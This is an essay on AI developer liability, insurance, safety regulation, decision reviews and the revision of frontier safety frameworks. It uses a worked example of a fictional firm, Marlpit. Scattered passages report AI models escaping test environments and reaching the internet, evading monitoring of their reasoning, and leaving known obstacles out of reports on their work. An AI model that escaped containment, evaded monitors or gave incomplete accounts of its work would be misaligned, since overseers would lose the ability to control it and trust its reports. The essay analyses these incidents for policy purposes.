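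Suppose a chain of clinics pays Marlpit $60,000 a year for an agent, the agent destroys appointment and billing records, and the clinics lose $2 million. If the contract caps Marlpit's liability at a year's fees, the clinics bear $1.94 million of the loss. A cap can be reasonable when the customer controls what the agent may access, but it makes less sense for a fault in the model, which the clinics could neither detect nor repair. The contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise that the clinics will cover Marlpit's costs if a third party sues over how they used the agent.

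These terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. The European directive also prevents a company from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

The clinics' own insurer might not pay for the harm. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

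Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $2 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year costing $20 million in total, and will almost never pay more than $40 million. If all 1,000 clinics use the same model and a single flaw would affect all of them, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $2 billion in a given year. The average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer now has to be able to pay $2 billion at once.

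Developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

### Why the largest harms cost a company too little

Even with perfect courts, liability fails for a very large disaster. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion precaution would remove that risk.

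| | Without the precaution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | $5 billion |

Society gains $5 billion on average if the company takes the precaution, and the company loses $4 billion. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A harm of $10 trillion would cost them no more than a harm of $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no more reason to prevent the larger harm than the smaller one.

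The figures make liability look more effective than it is, because they are calculated as if the victims always win. If the victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case, the company's expected payment is $500 million.

Even a developer worth $1 trillion, which would expect to pay the full $10 billion, might be unable to. Much of a fast-growing company's value is investors' hope of future profits, and that hope would disappear after a disaster on that scale, just when the victims needed the money.

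The calculation counts only money. The people who run the company would live through the disaster too, and most of them presumably don't want to cause one, which is a reason to think some developers would pay for the precaution anyway. But these motives don't protect the public from a developer that chooses not to pay.

### Ways to close the gap

One remedy is compulsory insurance. At a fair price, it makes the company pay every year for the risk of a remote disaster. In the example, a policy costs 1% of the amount it covers, and the company still risks its own $100 billion beyond that amount. It would therefore need more than $400 billion of cover before the total cost of going without the precaution passed $5 billion. The insurer would also have to check that the precaution was real and lower the price if it was.

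No insurer sells a policy large enough to cover an AI catastrophe. The closest precedent is the insurance of American nuclear power stations. Each operator must buy about $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all of them would contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. A government could insure AI developers itself and charge them a premium, but officials would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer facing a 1% estimate would lobby to have it lowered to 0.1%.

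The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging companies for near misses while they can still pay. Suppose the carelessness in the example also creates a 20% chance of a small breach that does $1 million of damage, and the same precaution would prevent it. To make the precaution worth buying, a court would have to award a little over $20 billion for the small breach. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so here they would usually be less than $10 million. Ordinary damages for something like the Medicare breach would be smaller still, even though its value as a warning was much greater than the loss it caused.

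Personal liability does not have this limit, because an executive can go to prison however little money the company has. Walsh favours it, and according to Bot Mutiny he argued that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The Australian review instead suggests exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the company intended, so the offence would avoid Hattie's problem. But as described, it would apply to the company, so a fine, like damages, would be limited by what the company could pay.

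The threat of prison could also drive careful people out of the jobs where they are most needed, and give those who remain a reason not to write down their doubts. It would be fairest to reserve prison for people who hid a warning or ignored one without giving a reason.

A regulator can order the company to take the $5 billion precaution, whatever the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has the advantage where companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability has the advantage where companies know much more than the regulator about the risks. Frontier developers know more than their regulators and could not pay for a catastrophe, so there is a good case for using both regulation and liability.

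### Should obeying safety law protect a company?

If a developer fully complies with a safety law and its model still hurts someone, should the victim be able to sue? US courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, but they treat compliance as evidence of care rather than a complete defence.

Some lawmakers have proposed giving developers more protection. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given a developer a defence against some injury and property claims if an approved private body had certified its model. In the same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress. It would shield developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain technical information.

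There are decent arguments for a liability shield. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may think the danger was more obvious beforehand than it was. Courts in the fifty states may disagree about what a careful developer does, and a company can't follow rules that nobody has stated. A shield can also reward companies for joining a voluntary scheme they would otherwise ignore.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's November essay as saying that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei's position concedes less than it may seem to, because he wants companies to pay only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. A stricter rule, like the one American courts apply to blasting with explosives, would make a developer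 pay even if it had been careful.

American medical law shows that a regulator's review of a product can justify shielding its maker from some lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company, even though the same regulator had approved the drug's warning label. The Court was interpreting two different statutes, so the cases don't establish a clear principle, but the device ruling at least protected a judgement that an official had made after examining the product.

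A shield based on today's state AI laws would protect developers that meet a much weaker standard. Marlpit could lower the filter requirement in its own framework and still comply with California's SB 53, so a compliance defence would let it set the limits of its own liability. The additional attacks would hit hospitals that had no part in writing the framework, and those hospitals would also lose the right to sue.

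Shielding a developer from lawsuits would be easier to defend if an official had examined the particular danger, the developer had disclosed everything it knew, and a fund paid the victims instead.

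## Going back to a decision and to the rules behind it

A court usually reviews a release only after the model has hurt someone. The company can revisit its decision much sooner, while it can still narrow access or withdraw the model, and it can also revisit the rules behind that decision. Outsiders find changes to the rules harder to judge, because a company may rewrite a rule after learning something or because the rule has become inconvenient.

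### What should reopen a decision

Any event that undermines an assumption behind a release should reopen the decision, and so should a scheduled review date, even if nothing seems to have happened.

| Trigger | Example | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months | Anything that has changed slowly |
| A new ability or tool | OpenAI builds "dots", agents that are always on, from GPT-6 Astra | Estimates of what one user can do with the model |
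| An incident | In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reaches the internet through a configuration error | The belief that the test environment is sealed |
| A failed safeguard | GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests | Approvals that rely on that monitoring |
| A changed threat | Someone publishes better software for running agents | Estimates of how many attacks succeed |

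The September incident suggests that OpenAI now reacts faster. In May, staff saw agents reaching the internet, but the tests continued. This time, the company's monitors detected the model's limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

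New tools are easier to overlook because the model stays the same. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots to Astra's system card on 29 September, 26 days after the model's release. If a company approved a model on the assumption that people would type requests and read the answers, it needs to make a new decision, as well as add an appendix, when the model runs as an agent that works all night.

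A company needs both event-triggered and scheduled reviews, because an event trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Scheduled reviews catch what nobody noticed, but slowly. If a filter fails at a random moment and the only review comes every six months, the failure lasts three months on average before anyone looks.

### Who should hold the review

The person who made the decision should explain it, but should not review it alone. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students chose where to invest a company's research money. When their choice did badly, they gave it more money than students who had inherited the same choice. The decision-maker also chose which evidence to collect, so she is likely to collect the same kinds again. Anyone who objected at the time isn't neutral either, since he would like the review to show he was right.

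Marlpit could have the board's risk committee and an outside tester carry out the review together, and let either of them call for one. Whoever made the decision and whoever objected to it would both give evidence.

OpenAI has started to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and covers disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These groups evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so one of them may well produce a finding that leads OpenAI to reopen a decision. OpenAI's leadership would still decide how to respond, unless the board overruled them.

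A court can also make a developer revisit a decision. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and that the state asked for an order requiring safeguards.

### Reports and roadmaps that come round regularly

Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed routine of this kind. They cover every model the company has released and any internal model it thinks could add significant risk. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), each report must discuss how harm might occur, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version, so many insiders can compare it with what they know.

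Anthropic commits to writing the report, but no rating in it would require the company to stop. An outside review is compulsory only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model (a very high bar) and is, in Anthropic's own judgment, significantly redacted. In other cases, a review depends on the Long-Term Benefit Trust asking for one.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to say whether it has met them and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but the goals are "no hard commitments". The company sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic also commit a minimum amount of staff or money to the goals, which an outsider could check more easily than progress on a research problem.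 Even without that, a published goal is better than a private one, because anyone can see when its target date has passed.

Anthropic has also committed to making a serious effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection works better than its own, provided the cost is similar.

OpenAI ties its reviews to stages instead of dates. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. The company says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. But release is the last stage, so these reviews can't catch later changes. Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests. According to Samadi, when a result exceeds an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to a critical level of ability, plans protections and decides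 whether to accept the remaining risk. California requires quarterly summaries of internal risk.

Outsiders take part in several of these routines, but in each one the company decides what result is good enough.

### A decision record, filled in

Marlpit wants to sell an agent that finds and fixes security flaws in its customers' software. Its chief executive, Ruth Harkin, signs this record two days before the launch.

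| Part of the record | Entry for 10 January |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer the hosted agent to 400 checked business customers from 12 January, for use on their own systems only |
| Evidence | Outside testers tried 1,000 times to misuse the agent, and the filter stopped 970 attempts. Without a filter, the model can break into poorly defended networks unaided |
| Assumptions | 200 dangerous attempts a month, mostly from stolen accounts. One in 12 of those that get through ends in a successful attack |
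| Objection | Tomasz Bielak, head of security testing: attackers will split a job into harmless-looking steps, and the test hardly covered this |
| Written reply | Harkin, 9 January: partly accepted. The outside testers will repeat the test with split jobs by 9 April. Waiting until then would leave about 3,000 known flaws in customers' software unrepaired |
| Residual risk | Six dangerous requests a month get through, causing about one successful attack every two months, probably on a firm that isn't a customer |
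| Owner | Ruth Harkin |
| Can Marlpit undo it? | It can cut off access within an hour. It can't undo an attack |
| Expiry | 10 July. Access ends unless someone renews the decision, and the review starts a month earlier |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The engineer on duty removes the agent's network access if the filter stops less than 95% of any kind of test attack, or if anyone traces an attack on an outsider to the agent |

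Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary of such a record, with the owner's name, whether anyone challenged her and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the rest. If Marlpit withheld something from the summary, it would have to give a reason and say how long it would withhold it.

The expiry date matters because busy reviewers may miss the meeting. If they do, the permission lapses and the tighter setting applies. The tighter setting also applies if they miss the review of an emergency restriction.

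On 9 April the outside testers report that, in the repeat test, the filter stopped only 85% of their attempts when they split a job into harmless-looking steps. If every attacker learned to do this, 30 dangerous requests a month would get through instead of six.

The engineer on duty removes the agent's network access that afternoon but leaves it able to read code and suggest repairs. Within a week, the chair of the risk committee and an outside tester hold a review. Harkin argues that few attackers have discovered the trick. If only one in ten had, about eight requests a month would be getting through, not much worse than six. She may be right, but nobody can count the attackers who got past the filter unnoticed, which is why the condition in the record refers to a test.

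By 7 May engineers have retrained the filter to look across sessions, and in a fresh test it stops 96% of split jobs, which meets the 95% condition. But at 200 attempts a month, eight would get through each month and cause about two successful attacks every three months, more than Harkin accepted in January. The reviewers therefore restore network access only for the 300 customers who log in with a physical security key. Their accounts attract 120 of the 200 attempts.

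| | Record of 10 January | Finding of 9 April, before anyone acts | New record of 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops | 97% | 85% | 96% |
| Dangerous attempts a month | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Get through | 6 | 30 | About 5 |
| Successful attacks | 1 every 2 months | 5 every 2 months | 2 every 5 months |
| Customers with network access | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Expiry | 10 July | 10 July | 7 August |

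Without the January record, the reviewers would have seen that the filter had improved from 85% to 96% and would probably have restored access for all 400 customers.

### Sound decisions that end badly

If a criminal had used a split job to break into a clinic in March, before the repeat test, Harkin would look negligent, because Bielak had warned her about this method. The reviewers should still judge her by what she did with the warning. She answered it in writing, accepted part of it and set a date for the test. They could fault her reasoning for allowing three months for a test that takes two weeks, but that criticism would be just as valid if no break-in had happened.

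People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate, and the students rated the same choice lower when the patient died.

Reckless decisions turn out well more often than one might expect. If 100 careful releases each have a 1% chance of disaster, and 100 reckless ones each have a 10% chance, then on average one careful release and ten reckless ones end in disaster. The other 90 reckless releases end well, and their companies may promote the people responsible. NASA was in a similar position each time a shuttle landed safely with damaged seals.

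In this example, the odds after a disaster are ten to one that the decision was reckless, so a disaster is a good reason to open a review. Reviewers learn very little from a good outcome, because 90 of the 189 releases that ended well were reckless. Marlpit should therefore also review a random sample of the decisions that seem to have gone fine.

### Time to build and time to check

A review isn't much use if it ends after the company has already trained the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long building and checking each took. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. The team has to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. Rosenbacke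 and colleagues avoid the phrase "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete.

A developer builds up review debt when it trains or deploys a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. This can happen even when checking a model takes less time than building it. Suppose Marlpit takes 60 days to build each model and 30 to check it, but each model raises five serious questions and the review settles only four. After six models, Marlpit has six open questions, and the newest model may have inherited behaviour that nobody could explain in the first.

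So the developer should also publish, in advance, what it must finish before taking the next step. Marlpit might promise not to start a training run until it has reviewed every serious incident and either resolved each open question or accepted it in writing. Someone still has to judge whether a question is resolved, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that rules only move discretion elsewhere.

Neither duration measures safety, since Marlpit could halve its time to check by dropping half the questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both numbers as soon as they matter, so they would have the supervisor measure the durations. Until a supervisor exists, a developer should publish its definitions with the figures.

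AI may soon do much of the checking. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work before long, including defending against other models. That would make checking faster, but it might not reduce the debt. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A review by such a model could finish early because the model had omitted the hardest part.

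### Who may change the rules

Revising a policy often is not a bad sign in itself. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's changes to its policy because they don't expect today's frameworks to remain adequate as models improve.

If a company amends its framework the same way it approves launches, the people who want a launch can also loosen the rule blocking it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves launch approval to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the officer who proposes changes to the policy also interprets it.

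Marlpit could let a stricter rule take effect at once, but require a 60-day wait and the board's approval for a looser one. The looser rule also wouldn't apply to any model already in testing. This would stop Marlpit from lowering its filter requirement the week before a release.

California's SB 53 requires developers to explain significant changes to their frameworks, but the framework the law covers may not be the one people debate. OpenAI's official framework for California is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". This only partly overlaps with the company's better-known, voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Either company could probably weaken its voluntary framework without being legally required to explain why.

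### Telling learning from weakening

Suppose Marlpit lowers its filter requirement from 95% to 90% and says it has adopted a harder test. An outsider can ask how last year's filter performs on both tests. If it stopped 95% of attacks in the old test and stops 85% in the new one, the new requirement is stricter. If it stops 96% in the new one, Marlpit has weakened its rule.

The same method works on a whole framework, by picking a model, real or imagined, and asking what each version would have required. Before February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the framework kept only a higher threshold, AI that compresses two years of progress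 into one, and made the equivalent of the affirmative case a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case for a model between the two thresholds under the old version, but such a model triggers nothing similar now.

Anthropic gave public reasons for its largest changes, including dropping its promise to pause. It gave none for removing radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, or for deleting the references to hacking, which the old version had listed only as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Yet on the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, which the company withheld six weeks later because of its hacking ability. Deleting the references may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't judge that without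 a stated reason.

A marked-up copy helps readers find such changes. Anthropic lists one for each of the smaller revisions, 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. Anthropic may have rewritten so much of the text for 3.0 that a marked-up copy would have been unreadable. In that case, a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have served the same purpose.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them vaguer without clear justification. They conclude that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish change logs and reasons. They also want each company to state the most risk it will accept, partly because people would notice if it later raised that limit. Every company scored below 25% on stating such a limit.

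### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI's April 2025 revision improved its rules in some ways and weakened them in others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. Part of this apparent loosening came from a change of labels, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new rating describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied.

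Other changes did reduce OpenAI's commitments. The company stopped testing models before release for their power to manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring. It also said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge this publicly. Fortune understood the change to cover even models of "critical risk". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But he thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

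OpenAI appeared to be learning from events when it announced another rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described in the existing rules, which mostly date from 2023. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. It said the new version would cover training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It also tightened its practice immediately instead of waiting for the new version.

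There are also reasons for doubt. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra under the framework it had just called too narrow. The Financial Times had reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Axios lists several senior people who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. People who wrote a rule usually remember why they wrote it. After they leave, their successors may delete the rule as clutter unless someone has written down the reason for it.

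Three months after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the old categories, which is better than having no rules until the new ones are ready. In the preparedness assessment in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), the company rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting this, but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

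OpenAI has published parts of what may become the new framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Both this proposal and the stage reviews OpenAI described in November go further than the 2025 framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

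But OpenAI can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a requirement in its framework. When the new version of the framework appears, readers can apply it to Astra. If Astra would need at least the protections it needed in September, the new version has kept or raised the old standard. If a model like Astra would no longer count as Critical, or could be released with weaker protections, OpenAI should have to give a reason that doesn't depend on what its rivals have released.
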